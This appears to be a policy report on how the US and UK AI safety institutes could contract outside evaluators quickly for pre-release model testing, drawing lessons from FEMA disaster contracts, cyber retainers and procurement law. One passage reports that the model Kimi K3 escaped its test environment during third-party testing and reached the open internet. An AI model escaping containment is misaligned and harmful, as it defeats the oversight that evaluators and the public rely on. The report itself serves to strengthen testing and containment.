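The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, FEMA's parent department, then reviewed FEMA's contracting in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria. *FEMA's Advance Contract Strategy for Disasters in Puerto Rico* (2020) found that 49 of 241 new contracts, about a fifth, were for goods or services that existing advance contracts covered. The auditors asked the officers responsible for 44 of the 49 why they had not used the advance contracts. Some said the existing supplier could not deliver in time or cost too much, and others believed they had to prefer local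 firms. They could produce documents supporting the decision in only four cases. Some advance suppliers really had run out of capacity, so the officers' reasons may have been good, but without documents nobody could check them afterwards.

FEMA has since tightened its rules. According to GAO, FEMA issued guidance in February 2020 telling officers to use an available advance contract first and to justify in writing any decision not to. A May 2021 directive specifies who must look for gaps in coverage. GAO now considers all nine of its 2018 recommendations implemented, but its June 2026 review found continuing confusion within FEMA about who should encourage state and local governments to set up their own contracts.

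CAISI and AISI are far smaller than FEMA, so their scientists are more likely to know about a testing contract. The officials who place the orders are more likely than the scientists to overlook it, because they work for NIST and DSIT and handle many other purchases. A short list of what each testing contract covers, with its expiry date and remaining value, would take very little work to maintain.

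### Suppliers with no capacity left

A contract can include a delivery time without binding the supplier to it, as FEMA's tarpaulin contracts show. In 2014 FEMA signed contracts with three small businesses and then added an expectation that they would deliver up to 150,000 tarpaulins within 96 hours of an emergency order. According to GAO, the firms did not have to meet that deadline because FEMA did not expect them to keep stock on its behalf. In practice, FEMA used the contracts to refill its own warehouses.

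When supplies ran short after the 2017 hurricanes, FEMA recorded that the three firms with advance contracts had reached their capacity. It then gave Bronze Star, a company without an advance contract, a $21.2 million contract for tarpaulins on 5 October and a $9.2 million contract for plastic sheeting five days later. HSToday reports that FEMA cancelled both on 6 November because nothing had arrived. DHS OIG's *FEMA Should Not Have Awarded Two Contracts to Bronze Star LLC* (2019) found that FEMA had never verified that the company could meet either delivery schedule. An emergency contract can therefore be signed quickly and still lead to a month's delay, which is a reason for an AI institute not to rely mainly on the urgency exception.

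FEMA ran short of meals because its advance suppliers reached capacity after Hurricane Harvey, so after Maria it held a new competition with looser nutritional requirements. Two of the winners already held advance contracts but supplied the new meals at different prices. When Irma struck Florida, some debris contractors working in Texas after Harvey did not honour their existing Florida contracts.

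The Florida case is probably the closest parallel to AI testing. Several buyers had contracts with the same firms, and each buyer's arrangement looked sound until they all needed help at the same time. CAISI and the European Commission could have the same problem with SecureBio. An institute can reduce this risk by asking each evaluator which other buyers have a claim on the same staff and which buyer has priority.

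### Terms written for the previous emergency

The Army Corps had written its debris contracts broadly enough to cover any disaster, but it had mostly used them after hurricanes. Buyers often price hurricane debris by volume, but debris from the California wildfires had to be priced by weight and wrapped to prevent contamination. Federal, state and local officials also expected different things from the contractors, including which structures they would remove and how much contamination could remain in the soil. The Corps responded by drafting ordering instructions and recording prices from the wildfires for use in later orders.

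This problem would be worse in AI testing because each new model can differ from the last in ways that affect the test. A contract for "biological evaluation" might cover a study of a model that directs laboratory robots, but not set a price for the robots or define what counts as a finished test. An institute could reduce the delay by pricing common components separately, such as a day of expert time or a volunteer session, and combining them for each order.

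The contracts' financial limits were also based on smaller emergencies. FEMA had to raise its ceilings for bottled water and telecommunications during the response, and in 2018 it introduced a clause that lets officers raise some ceilings in steps during a declared disaster. CAISI's $3 million ceiling for chemical and biological work might need a similar clause.

### Expired contracts and missing money

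FEMA was often late in replacing expiring standing contracts. Its main contracts for helping individual survivors were due to end in May 2014, but it did not replace them through competition until May 2018. In the meantime, it extended the old contracts and then signed a non-competitive replacement with the existing suppliers. GAO found that at least ten of the 72 FEMA advance contracts used in 2017 were similar stopgaps. Six of these stopgaps accounted for about $778 million of spending on the 2017 disasters.

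In one case, FEMA's contract for telephone, data and television services for deployed staff lapsed in June 2014, and the agency had neither a stopgap nor a replacement until January 2015. Because of staff turnover and poor records, officials could no longer explain the gap, and they had to ask the supplier whether FEMA had exercised an option to extend the contract.

Delays usually occurred because officials wanted to change the requirements but finished the new plans only after the old contract had expired. FEMA's guidance allowed contracting officers 240 to 300 days to replace contracts of this size once those plans were complete. An AI testing contract is much smaller, but NIST needed 134 days for its chemical and biological agreements. On that timetable, an institute whose agreements end in August would need to start drafting early enough to publish its first notice by early April.

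An on-call contract can also fail while it is in force if its funding lapses. FEMA pays private companies to staff its disaster hotline and renews their funding every 30 days, which lets it spend less in quiet months. After flash floods in Texas on 4 July 2025, the funding lapsed on 5 July and did not resume until late on 10 July. *DHS took 5 days to fund Texas flooding hotline, federal records show* (Hersher, 2025) reports from internal logs that FEMA answered just over 15,000 of about 55,000 calls between 6 and 10 July. FEMA said that it had responded to every caller, but a memo from its acting head described most calls going unanswered. The acting head also told Congress that the contract had never lapsed. Christopher Byrne, a retired contracting officer, agreed that the umbrella contract had continued, but said that he could not tell a contractor to work without money.

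The delay came from a rule introduced in June 2025, when the Secretary of Homeland Security began to require her personal approval for spending above $100,000, including orders under existing contracts. HSGAC Minority staff, who work for the Democrats on the Senate's homeland security committee, obtained the department's internal tracker. The hotline request is dated 3 July in the tracker, the day before the floods, so approval took seven days. Approved requests took three weeks on average, and the true average may be higher because most of the 1,062 requests were still waiting when the tracker ended in September. The staff report is partisan, but its hotline dates broadly match the contract records Hersher used.

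If the Commerce Department had such a rule, CAISI's $300,000 study would need the Secretary's approval. Even with a good contract, a seven-day wait for approval would fail the five-day test, and a three-week wait would fail the 14-day test. An institute can guard against such delays by getting a year's testing budget approved in advance, if its department allows that, and by avoiding funding periods that end every few weeks.

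### Cyber incident response retainers

A cyber incident response retainer lets a buyer call in a security firm when attackers break into its network. Terms vary, but the contract usually allows the firm a few hours for the first call and longer for investigators to arrive on site. If the firm is late, the remedy is often a credit against the bill. The buyer commonly pays a standing fee that includes a block of hours. If no incident occurs, the hours may expire, or the buyer may be able to use them for training or security checks.

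Suppose, for illustration, that a ministry pays a firm £50,000 a year for 200 hours of emergency cyber help. The firm agrees to call back within two hours of a report and to have an investigator on site within 24. When the ministry reports a break-in, it has already bought the hours, so it doesn't have to place a new order. If the firm calls back after 90 minutes but its investigator arrives after 30 hours, it has missed only the second deadline. A credit of 5% of the annual fee for the delay would be worth £2,500, which may be far less than the damage done in the extra six hours.

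Prepaid hours would suit an AI institute because little of the access window would be spent on ordering. The response deadline would need to apply to the date when named specialists become available, since an evaluator could answer an email within two hours and still have nobody free to test for two weeks. Evaluators could still miss that deadline, as FEMA's tarpaulin suppliers missed theirs.

The cyber model also depends on conditions that AI testing lacks. The ministry can let investigators into its own network, but the developer controls access to an unreleased model. Incident response, like the security tests in AISI's draw-down contract, follows fairly settled methods that many firms offer. A firm with 200 clients can keep its investigators busy because few clients have a serious incident in the same week. An evaluator with three government clients cannot spread its costs this way, particularly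 if all three want to test the same model.

### How far the disaster comparison reaches

FEMA can stockpile tarpaulins and replace them from any supplier that meets the specification. The nearest equivalent in AI testing is a finished benchmark, which an institute can also store. But testing also needs specialists, who can't be stockpiled, and few people can judge whether a model's advice on handling a virus would work. When FEMA ran short of meals, it relaxed the nutritional requirements to attract more suppliers. An institute that relaxed its requirements for virologists might get a test it couldn't trust.

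Engineering and housing inspections resemble AI model testing more closely than supplying goods does, because they also depend on trained people. But engineers and inspectors far outnumber specialists in AI biosecurity, and they rarely have to invent a method for a new hurricane. Evaluators testing an unfamiliar capability may spend most of the access window designing the test, even if the order is placed instantly.

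Delays can matter more in AI testing than in disaster relief. A tarpaulin that arrives three weeks late can still keep the rain out, but a test that finishes three weeks late may have no effect on the release. Unlike a hurricane, though, a release can be postponed, so an institute whose evaluators are all busy can ask the developer for another week.

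## From signed order to first test

Suppose CAISI signs the order for its $300,000 biological study on the Wednesday after access opens. The evaluator now has to do the work, but CAISI may be unable to give it the model. CAISI controls only some of the decisions still needed before testing can start. The developer has to accept an outside tester and set up accounts, someone has to check the evaluator's security and its other clients, and an ethics board has to approve the use of volunteers.

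### The developer's consent

A developer that lets CAISI test a model has not necessarily agreed to let CAISI's contractors test it. The documents that would show whether it has are mostly secret. Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024) reports that NIST withheld its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic because of "commercial sensitivities". In August 2026, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House China committee, asked the Commerce Secretary why CAISI had reportedly removed documentation about its testing agreements.

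NIST's public summary of the May 2026 agreements allows "evaluators from across government" to take part, which covers staff from other agencies, but it does not mention contractors. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) promises AISI "priority technical access" to the company's frontier models. It lasts 36 months, is not legally binding, and also does not mention contractors. An official should therefore assume that an outside evaluator needs separate permission, unless the confidential terms provide it.

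A clause in NIST's *ARIA Data Transfer Agreement* would solve much of this problem. The agreement is a template for a separate programme that studies how chatbots behave with ordinary users. A company that signs it accepts that NIST will use contractors the template does not name to run the test website and manage the users. NIST stays responsible for its obligations when it delegates. The pilot tests concerned tasks such as planning meals and avoiding television spoilers, so the companies risked little, but the developer of an unreleased model would probably want to know who the contractors were.

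As a workable compromise, the developer and the institute could agree on a list of evaluators once a year. When a model arrived, the developer would have, say, two working days to object to the evaluator chosen from it. Without such a list, no rule limits how long the developer may take to answer. The European Commission is in a stronger position because, under the AI Act, a developer's objection to an expert does not automatically stop an evaluation.

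Consent also depends on which government is asking. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI, so if AISI had signed an order to test it, the evaluator would have had nothing to test. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says the model went only to approved partners when it launched on 1 September 2026. An evaluator that was itself an approved partner could have had the model, but its terms with Anthropic might well have barred it from testing on AISI's behalf.

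### Confidentiality

The developer will normally want a confidentiality agreement with the evaluator as well as with the institute. U.S. procurement law may also require the agreement with the evaluator. Under the traditional FAR text, a contractor that sees other companies' proprietary information while advising the government must agree with those companies to protect it, and the contracting officer must obtain copies of the agreements.

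The parties have to settle who at the evaluator may know about the model, what the evaluator may keep, and what it may publish. The ARIA template, for example, requires NIST to delete the provider's software and data within 60 days of the project's end, apart from one copy for its records, and lets either side end the agreement with 30 days' notice. It also lets NIST publish anonymised logs of what users asked and what the model answered, which developers are unlikely to accept for a biological test of an unreleased model.

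The evaluator must also be free to tell the institute everything it finds. An evaluator that already works for the developer may have a confidentiality agreement that forbids this, so an existing agreement does not always save time. The institute's lawyers should read any such agreement beforehand.

Negotiating a confidentiality agreement from scratch can easily use up a two-week access window. If the evaluator and developer sign a general agreement in advance, they need only a short annex when the model arrives, giving its code name, the staff who will see it and the date when confidentiality ends. An institute working with four evaluators and five developers would need 20 such agreements, one for each pair, which is a good reason to offer everyone the same text.

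The government may also restrict publication. In *CAISI Letter*, sent to two White House officials, US Senator Budd (2026) mentioned reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. CAISI and AISI still released a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in July, so any such instruction had exceptions or did not last. Before joining a standing agreement, a non-profit evaluator that depends on publishing its research should find out whether it may at least describe its methods.

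### Security of people and systems

According to NIST, developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. This lets testers measure what a model can do without first getting around its refusals. But a stolen password to one of these versions is more dangerous than a stolen password to the public version, so a developer can reasonably ask for stricter security from an outside evaluator than from an ordinary customer.

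Most of the usual checks can take place before a model arrives. For example, AISI's proposed framework would have required a basic cybersecurity certificate and a plan for handling sensitive government material. An evaluator can renew such a certificate every year and keep a list of vetted staff.

The evaluator also has to keep the model inside the test environment. Khanna reports that in August 2026 Kimi K3 escaped its environment during third-party testing and reached the open internet. An evaluator can check its environment in advance with a released model, but a more capable model may find a way out that the earlier one missed. The check should therefore be repeated whenever a model is much better at hacking than its predecessors.

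Nationality is harder to plan for, because the rules can change during a test. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) says the order apparently applied to foreigners anywhere, including those living in the United States. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says it also covered foreign employees of American companies. Anthropic responded by disabling access to the models.

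The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, 18 days later. A 14-day test starting on 12 June would have been impossible, even with an all-American team. Parts of the NSA temporarily lost Mythos 5 during the dispute, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). An evaluator can limit the damage from narrower restrictions by keeping enough American citizens on its list to staff a study. It can't do much about a complete shutdown, except agree in advance that the order's deadline will move.

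CAISI employs only US citizens and has them work in person, although NIST's *Careers at CAISI* says that "some forms of engagement" may allow other arrangements. These rules are for employees, so a foreign evaluator, or an American one with foreign staff, should ask before signing whether similar rules apply to contractors.

### Classified testing

In 2026 the United States moved part of its AI testing into classified settings. CAISI's May agreements support testing there, and the June executive order created a classified process for measuring cyber capabilities. Outside evaluators now cannot qualify for this classified work within any realistic access window.

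An American company needs a government agency or a cleared contractor to sponsor it for a security clearance, and its staff need personal clearances, which generally go only to US citizens. The process commonly takes many months. A small evaluator with no classified work may have trouble finding a sponsor, because agencies sponsor companies they need for classified contracts. CAISI would have to decide at least a year ahead which evaluators it wanted for classified work, and write the clearance requirement into their contracts.

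Clearances last for years, but some steps recur with each model. The model has to reach the classified computers, and the evaluator's cleared staff need permission to see the particular programme. Defense One points out that government "access" might mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy in a government environment, or using it to test the security of classified networks. A password may be enough for the first, but the other two would probably need security approval.

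Classification can also make the findings less useful. According to Breaking Defense (2026), the executive order lets the agencies decide whether to tell developers the results of the NSA's assessments. An evaluator could find a serious weakness and be forbidden to describe it to the company that could fix it. Before the test, the institute should decide who may warn the developer and in what form.

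The Federation of American Scientists' proposal to use federally funded research centres avoids most of the delay, because those centres already have cleared staff and secure buildings. Specialists without clearances could write hacking tasks from public material for the cleared staff to run. This division of work suits a laboratory study less well, because the specialists need to watch the volunteers and read the model's answers. But the executive order's classified process covers only cyber capabilities, so a biological study may be able to stay outside it.

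It is unclear how much classified testing of unreleased models has taken place. In August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted "access to all the models", but he did not say whether any developer had provided a model before release.

### Accounts, usage limits and computing capacity

After these approvals, the developer's engineers have to make the model available. In the ARIA programme, the provider keeps the model on its own servers and sends NIST login details and connecting software. Technical requirements include accepting prompts of at least 512 characters and letting testers reset the model to a starting state that must not change during the project. A fixed starting state is important for pre-release tests because the developer may still be revising the model. If it replaces the model on day 5, the evaluator may have to start again.

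A working account can still be too slow. Developers limit how many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) a user can process each minute. The minimum running time is

tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt ÷ tokens allowed per minute.

Suppose an evaluator has 200 hacking tasks, runs each ten times, and expects each attempt to use two million tokens. The test needs four billion tokens, which would take at least five and a half days at a limit of 500,000 tokens a minute, or about a day and a half at two million. A set of 600 written questions, each asked ten times at 5,000 tokens, would take only an hour at the lower limit. The evaluator can work this out months ahead and ask for the limit it needs, but only the developer can grant it, and a developer preparing a launch may be short of computing capacity.

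The evaluator should also confirm that the model works properly before trusting any results, because a model that cannot use its tools due to a faulty connection will look less dangerous than it is. In its 2026 inquiry about hosting open-weight models, NIST required suppliers to have a checklist for testing that they were serving each model correctly, including its use of tools, and forbade them to keep CAISI's data. An institute could ask the same of developers.

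The institute can remove many of these faults by rehearsing with a released model once or twice a year. The evaluator would use the same software and type of account, and run a few tasks from start to finish. Each new model will still need fresh credentials and a short trial. This might take an afternoon or several days, depending mainly on how quickly the developer's engineers answer questions.

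### Approval for studies with volunteers

The Common Rule, the U.S. regulations that protect people in federally supported research, requires an institutional review board to approve a study before any volunteer takes part, unless the study is exempt. The board, a committee independent of the research team, considers the risks, how researchers will recruit people and what they will tell them. An agency can award a contract before the study plans are definite, so the order may well come weeks before the approval.

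A low-risk online study may be exempt or need only one reviewer. A study in which novices carry out laboratory procedures is more likely to go to the full board, which may meet only once a month. The laboratory's biosafety committee, if it has one, and the agency paying for the study may also want to review it. In Britain, a university or government ethics committee would typically review the study on its own timetable.

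An evaluator can obtain most of the approval in advance by submitting a general protocol. The protocol would fix the laboratory procedure (using harmless materials), the number of volunteers, their payment and the rules for stopping, but leave the model's name blank. When the model arrived, the evaluator would ask the board to approve an amendment adding it to the protocol. Boards can usually approve minor changes without a full meeting.

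But the board may not consider the change minor if the new model comes without safeguards or can give much more dangerous advice. The evaluator should ask the board in advance which changes it would treat as minor. Secrecy is another difficulty, because the volunteers have to sign confidentiality agreements and the consent form may have to leave out the developer's name.

### Conflicts of interest in American law

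The evaluators best able to start quickly are often those that already work for the developer, because they may have accounts, a confidentiality agreement and staff who know its systems. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic credited SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science with helping to develop virology tasks for testing its Claude Opus 4 model. Three months later, all three won places on CAISI's chemical and biological agreements. If CAISI wanted to test the next Anthropic model, three of its five evaluators would have done paid or collaborative work for Anthropic.

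American procurement law calls this an organisational conflict of interest. Fox Rothschild's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* lists the three kinds that courts and tribunals have developed from Subpart 9.5 of the FAR, and each could occur in AI testing:

- **Impaired objectivity.** An evaluator's other interests could affect its judgement. If it earns $2 million a year from a developer and $300,000 from CAISI, it has a financial reason not to upset the developer.
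- **Unequal access to information.** An evaluator learns something confidential through government work that helps it win another contract, such as a rival's prices or test methods.
- **Biased ground rules.** An evaluator helps CAISI write the requirements for a study and then bids to carry it out.

Under the traditional rules, the contracting officer must identify potential conflicts of interest as early as possible and then avoid, neutralise or mitigate the significant ones before award. The officer can choose another evaluator, exclude the conflicted one from part of the work, or ask for separate teams. A senior official can waive the rule in writing if applying it would not be in the government's interest.

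Separate teams help protect confidential information, because one team can keep it from the other. They do little for impaired objectivity, as GAO has repeatedly held, because both teams work for the same organisation and share its financial interest. An evaluator with six biologists also could not divide them into two useful teams. A better remedy for impaired objectivity might be for CAISI to set the scoring rules beforehand and have its own staff, or a second evaluator, score a sample of the results.

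The rules may change, but slowly. The government proposed a fuller set in January 2025 (Federal Register, *Federal Acquisition Regulation*, 2025). According to Policy Risk's *Government Finally Notices Contractors Might Have Conflicts of Interest*, the proposal would have required bidders to disclose relevant relationships with clients and industry, and winners to report new conflicts promptly during the work. Some subcontractors would have had the same duty. Fox Rothschild notes that the overhauled Part 3 did not adopt the proposal. According to Greenberg Traurig, a further proposal for that part, from June 2026, covers improper business practices and personal conflicts. CAISI can write the disclosure duties into its own agreements without waiting for a new rule.

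### The British counterpart

Britain's Procurement Act 2023 requires a buyer to take all reasonable steps to identify conflicts of interest and keep them under review. The buyer must prepare a conflicts assessment before publishing a tender notice. If a conflict would give a supplier an unfair advantage that the buyer cannot avoid, the buyer must exclude that supplier.

But the Act defines a conflict by the interests of ministers and people who act for the buyer in the procurement. It would cover an AISI official who owned shares in a bidder, or a consultant who helped write the tender and then bid for the work. An evaluator that takes money from the developer whose model it tests is not obviously covered, because it does not influence the purchase. In the Google DeepMind memorandum, DSIT and the company disclaim any intention to create organisational conflicts in future procurements, but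 this too concerns buying rather than the independence of a test.

AISI has to address the evaluator's independence in the contract. British government terms commonly require a supplier to report conflicts of interest and let the buyer end the contract if they can't be resolved. For AI testing, AISI would need to add that paid work for the model's developer counts as a conflict.

### Several governments and the evaluator's own research

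Work for a second government creates a conflict even when no developer pays the evaluator. SecureBio, for example, has contracts with both CAISI and the European Commission. If CAISI gave it early access to a model that the American government did not want to share with allies, SecureBio could not warn the Commission, even though the Commission also pays it to identify biological risks. Similarly, tests built under the Commission's contract are supposed to stay private to the Commission, so SecureBio could not simply reuse them for CAISI.

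An evaluator's own research can affect its judgement in either direction. A group that has published warnings about biological risk may gain attention if a new model seems to confirm them, while a company that sells a benchmark may not want to report that the benchmark has become too easy. These interests are weaker than the interest created by a large contract, and nearly every expert has some, so excluding people for them would be impractical. The institute should ask evaluators to disclose these interests and should check their scoring.

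Conflicts of interest can also arise after the institute has signed an agreement, so a check at the start can't find them all. Scale AI announced a partnership with CAISI in February 2025. That June, Meta, which develops its own advanced models, bought 49% of Scale and became the evaluator's largest outside shareholder.

Personal connections can matter for reasons outside procurement law. In April 2026 the administration removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became head of CAISI. Khanna writes that many people attributed this to hostility towards his former employer. Whatever the reason, an evaluator that recruits from developers, as many do, could propose a team that meets every written rule but is politically unacceptable.

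A standing agreement can settle most of the procedure for handling conflicts of interest in advance. Evaluators can declare all their developer clients each year, with the approximate revenue from each, and agree to report changes within a few days. The agreement can set a limit, for example excluding any evaluator that gets more than a tenth of its income from the developer whose model is being tested. It can also specify who scores the results and who replaces an evaluator that has a conflict.

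For each model, the official must still check the evaluator's annual declaration for the developer's name, ask whether the evaluator has already worked on the model, and check whether individual staff own shares in the developer or recently worked there. The declaration also lets the official rule out obviously conflicted evaluators without telling any of them which developer is about to release a model. However, confidentiality agreements sometimes prevent evaluators from naming clients, so evaluators should negotiate an exception for disclosures to government buyers.

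### Published accounts of outside testers

No published account seems to describe an outside evaluator working under CAISI or AISI during a test of an unreleased model, so there are no dates for measuring the time between an order and the first test. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by 5 May 2026, some on models not yet released, but NIST does not mention contractors taking part. Asked in January 2026 which recent models AISI had received before release, a British minister replied that the government does not give "a running commentary on models being tested", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

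The closest case is Scale's partnership with CAISI, though it is a cooperative research agreement, under which a company and a federal laboratory work together, rather than a purchase of testing. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the partnership's first product, a set of 600 chemistry questions called DualChem, appeared on 28 October 2026, about 20 months after the partnership was announced. The government chose the subject, and Scale ran the questions on roughly 30 frontier models.

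Those 20 months include the time spent designing the questions and having experts review them, so they don't show how quickly Scale could start a test. The case shows that an outside company can develop an evaluation with CAISI and publish it, but not that a developer has let such a company use a model before release at CAISI's request.

### Annual and recurring conditions

The table splits each condition into the part an institute can settle in advance, usually with a yearly review, and the part that recurs with every model.

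| Condition | Who controls it | Settled in advance | Repeated for each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent to an outside tester | Developer | List of acceptable evaluators and a deadline for objections | Approval of the evaluator chosen |
| Confidentiality | Developer and evaluator | General agreement | Annex naming the model and staff |
| Ordinary security | Institute and developer | Certificates, staff vetting, test environment | Nationality rules; containment check for a more capable model |
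| Classified work | Government | Sponsorship, clearances, secure rooms | Permission for the programme; installation of the model |
| Accounts and capacity | Developer | Software, rehearsals, estimate of usage | Credentials, usage limits, trial run |
| Volunteers | Ethics board | General protocol | Amendment for the new model |
| Conflicts of interest | Institute | Declarations, limits, scoring rules, substitutes | Check against the developer, the model and named staff |

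The developer controls the recurring part of three rows in the table and can delay a fourth by withholding the technical details that the ethics board needs. An institute should therefore negotiate these points when it signs or renews its access agreement, because it will have little leverage once the access window opens.

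## Paying evaluators to be ready

An evaluator can have a signed agreement, vetted staff and the developer's consent, and still have nobody free when an institute calls. A place on a standing agreement does little to prevent this. Crown Commercial Service's *Core Terms* (2020) guarantee suppliers on Cyber Security Services 3 no "exclusivity, quantity or value of work". The agency pays each supplier one penny to make the agreement legally binding. An RM6200 order published by DSIT contains the same two clauses, and the agency's *CCS General Terms* (2025), for G-Cloud 15, also guarantee no work.

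Suppliers on Cyber Security Services 3 must devote enough people and expertise to each contract, but this duty helps a buyer only after the buyer has placed an order. Suppose an evaluator has six biologists who could each earn £1,200 a day elsewhere. Keeping all six free for a month of 20 working days would cost the evaluator £144,000 in lost fees. Without a guarantee of work, the evaluator will sell their time to someone else.

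### Four ways to pay for readiness

There are several ways an institute can give the evaluator a reason to keep people available. They differ mainly in who bears the cost in a year with little testing.

| Arrangement | Price | Speed | Risk of paying for idle time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed minimum | Ordinary rates | Little gain, because the evaluator doesn't know when work will come | Low, if the institute orders at least the minimum |
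| Monthly standby fee | A fee on top of the working rate | Large gain, if the contract names the staff and sets a starting time | High |
| Prepaid days | Ordinary rates, perhaps with a discount | No new order, but staff may still be busy | Moderate; lower if unused days can go to other work |
| Funded order with optional test packages | Fixed prices, probably with a premium for the uncertain date | A notice replaces a new order | Low, because the institute pays only for packages it activates |

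The guaranteed minimum in an IDIQ contract can't be very large, because *16.504 Indefinite-quantity contracts*, a section of the codified FAR, limits it to what the government is fairly certain to order. If CAISI guaranteed one $300,000 study to each of four evaluators, it might struggle to show that it would need all four studies. A smaller guarantee can still secure some cooperation. The US Energy Department's *Acquisition Regulation*, in *916.504 Indefinite-quantity contracts*, requires a minimum for every holder of a multiple-award contract, so that each is bound to take part in the ordering process for the whole term. CAISI could copy this rule, but a promise to compete for orders is much weaker than a promise to have six biologists available on a particular day.

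A standby fee can pay for that stronger promise. For £25,000 a month, for example, an evaluator might agree that six named specialists will start within two working days of a notice. In the United States, 31 U.S.C. § 3324 generally forbids the government to pay more than the value of the service it has already received. CAISI could probably comply by defining availability as the service and paying for it at the end of each month. It should also check occasionally that the specialists are available, perhaps by asking for their schedules.

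British rules are more permissive. HM Treasury's *Managing Public Money* treats advance payments as exceptional and normally requires specific Treasury approval, but it makes an exception for service contracts that require payment at the start, if the buyer can call on the service from the day it pays. A standby fee seems to fit this exception. Ending the arrangement could be expensive, though. The standard terms for Cyber Security Services 3 require 90 days' notice to end an order without a reason, and at £25,000 a month, the notice period would cost about £75,000.

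Prepaid days are harder to arrange in the United States because they are advance payments. The *FAR Overhaul* text allows an agency buying a commercial service to pay up to 15% of the contract price before work begins. The price must exceed the simplified acquisition threshold, and the contracting officer must find that such payments are appropriate or customary in that market. On a $1 million contract, CAISI could prepay $150,000, enough for 75 days at $2,000 each. It could not normally prepay any of the $300,000 study, which is below the threshold. The evaluator must also provide security, such as a bond or letter of credit, unless the officer accepts its finances as adequate. A small non-profit might find this difficult.

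AISI could use HM Treasury's exception for prepaid days if the evaluator were available from the date of payment. But the Treasury forbids departments to pay for something they have not received merely to avoid an underspend. If AISI had 40 unused days in March, it could use them for new hacking tasks or a rehearsal with a released model, provided the contract allowed such work.

The fourth arrangement combines some paid work with options. The institute signs one order for work it needs anyway, such as building tests, and the order lists further test packages at fixed prices. When a model arrives, the institute activates a package by written notice. The evaluator has already agreed to do the work, so it can't refuse or renegotiate the price.

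*17.207 Exercise of options* (2026) sets out the codified FAR's conditions for CAISI to use an option. The officer must first find that funds are available, that the option meets an existing need, and that using it is the most advantageous way to meet that need, and must give notice within the period stated in the contract. CAISI therefore does not have to commit money for every package when it signs. The overhaul removed the default five-year limit on options, according to Mondaq's *FAR Overhaul Series*, but CAISI would probably gain little because advisory services have a separate five-year limit.

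AISI would need to include the value of all the packages in the original competition. It would also need spending authority for them before a model arrived. HM Treasury's *Novel, Contentious or Repercussive Spending* (2026) says departments need Treasury consent for spending above their delegated limits. If DSIT is unsure whether a readiness fee counts as novel, it should ask the Treasury when it sets up the contract.

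Few existing vehicles are likely to contain these terms. DAU's *Indefinite-Delivery Contracts / IDIQ Contracts*, a guide from the Pentagon's training university for buyers, advises agencies to consider existing vehicles before creating their own, but says a new one may make sense for a recurring need. An institute that tests several models a year has such a need. Optional packages with a modest standby fee are probably the best combination for it, because the options set the work and price and the fee keeps evaluators available.

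### What a retainer adds to the day rate

The cost of a standby fee depends on how much testing the institute orders:

effective day rate = working rate + annual retainer ÷ days used.

Suppose, for illustration, that the working rate is £1,200 a day and the retainer is £300,000 a year. If the institute uses 300 days, the retainer adds £1,000 to each, so the effective rate is £2,200 a day. If it uses only 100 days, the effective rate is £4,200. The biological study takes 90 specialist days, so 300 days would cover a little over three such studies and 100 days a little over one.

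The retainer is very unlikely to save money. The original study assumed $2,000 a day, or about £1,530. Without a retainer, 300 days at that rate would cost about £460,000, compared with £660,000 under the retainer. The institute would have to use 900 days a year before the savings from the lower working rate covered the retainer fee. So in a year with three studies, it pays about £200,000 extra for speed. If only one of those studies would have been late without the retainer, the institute has paid almost the price of another study to get that one on time.

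The sum is also too small to keep a team idle. At £1,200 a day, £300,000 pays for 250 days, slightly more than one person's working year. An evaluator with six specialists would have to keep them on other work they could leave at two days' notice. The retainer buys first claim on their time, and the contract should state this.

Work for the institute itself is the easiest to interrupt. If the evaluator spent 100 days testing models and another 200 building benchmarks for the same institute, the effective daily rate would fall from £4,200 to £2,200. But the institute should order the benchmarks only if it wants them, since buying unnecessary work lowers the average rate without saving money.

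### The Cabinet Office's order with Capgemini

In 2024, the Cabinet Office placed an order that combined a small firm commitment with a much larger sum for later projects. The order was for expertise to help the public sector adopt AI responsibly, not for model testing (Cabinet Office, 2024). Capgemini won the contract, which began on 11 March, 56 days after bidding closed on 15 January.

The Cabinet Office's order form, issued under RM6200, gives an initial value of £349,250, which is 8% of the £4,349,250 maximum. Capgemini charged a firm price for two work packages, and a rate card set the price of staff for work that arose later. The Cabinet Office could add projects without a new competition, but the parties had to sign an addendum for each one with its scope, deliverables, acceptance criteria, milestones, governance and charges.

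An institute could use this structure for testing, but should change some of the terms. The supplier had to sign for each job, as in AISI's first contract with Capgemini, and could therefore delay it. An institute could avoid this by writing the addenda in advance, with blanks for the model's name and the dates, and pricing them in the original competition. It could then start each job by giving notice, without waiting for the supplier to sign.

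Funding could also delay a project, because the other £4 million was "subject to further funding approval". The order had no service credits, which are automatic deductions for poor service. Leaving them out may be reasonable for advice on adopting AI, but an evaluator that starts a week late can miss the whole access window.

Suppose AISI committed £350,000 to building and rehearsing tests, and added four optional laboratory studies at £230,000 each. The maximum would be £1.27 million. If AISI had approval for the full sum at the start of the year, it could order any of the studies without another funding decision. If it needed only one, it would pay £580,000 in total.

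### Describing a test before the model exists

AISI has already bought work in numbered packages. In an order dated 19 September 2024, DSIT bought two packages of private "capture the flag" evaluations from Rethink Priorities. These are hacking puzzles in which the solver must find hidden text. The Prolific contract also describes studies without naming a model. DSIT specified the approximate number of studies and participants, and expected tasks in the studies of AI's effects on people to take 10 to 90 minutes. Prolific could price recruitment from those figures without knowing what participants would be asked to do.

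A testing package needs more detail. The institute can fix the tasks, the number of attempts, the people required, the price and the report's due date. It leaves the model's name, its account details and any special handling rules blank. The packages below are illustrative. Results are due the stated number of working days after the first test.

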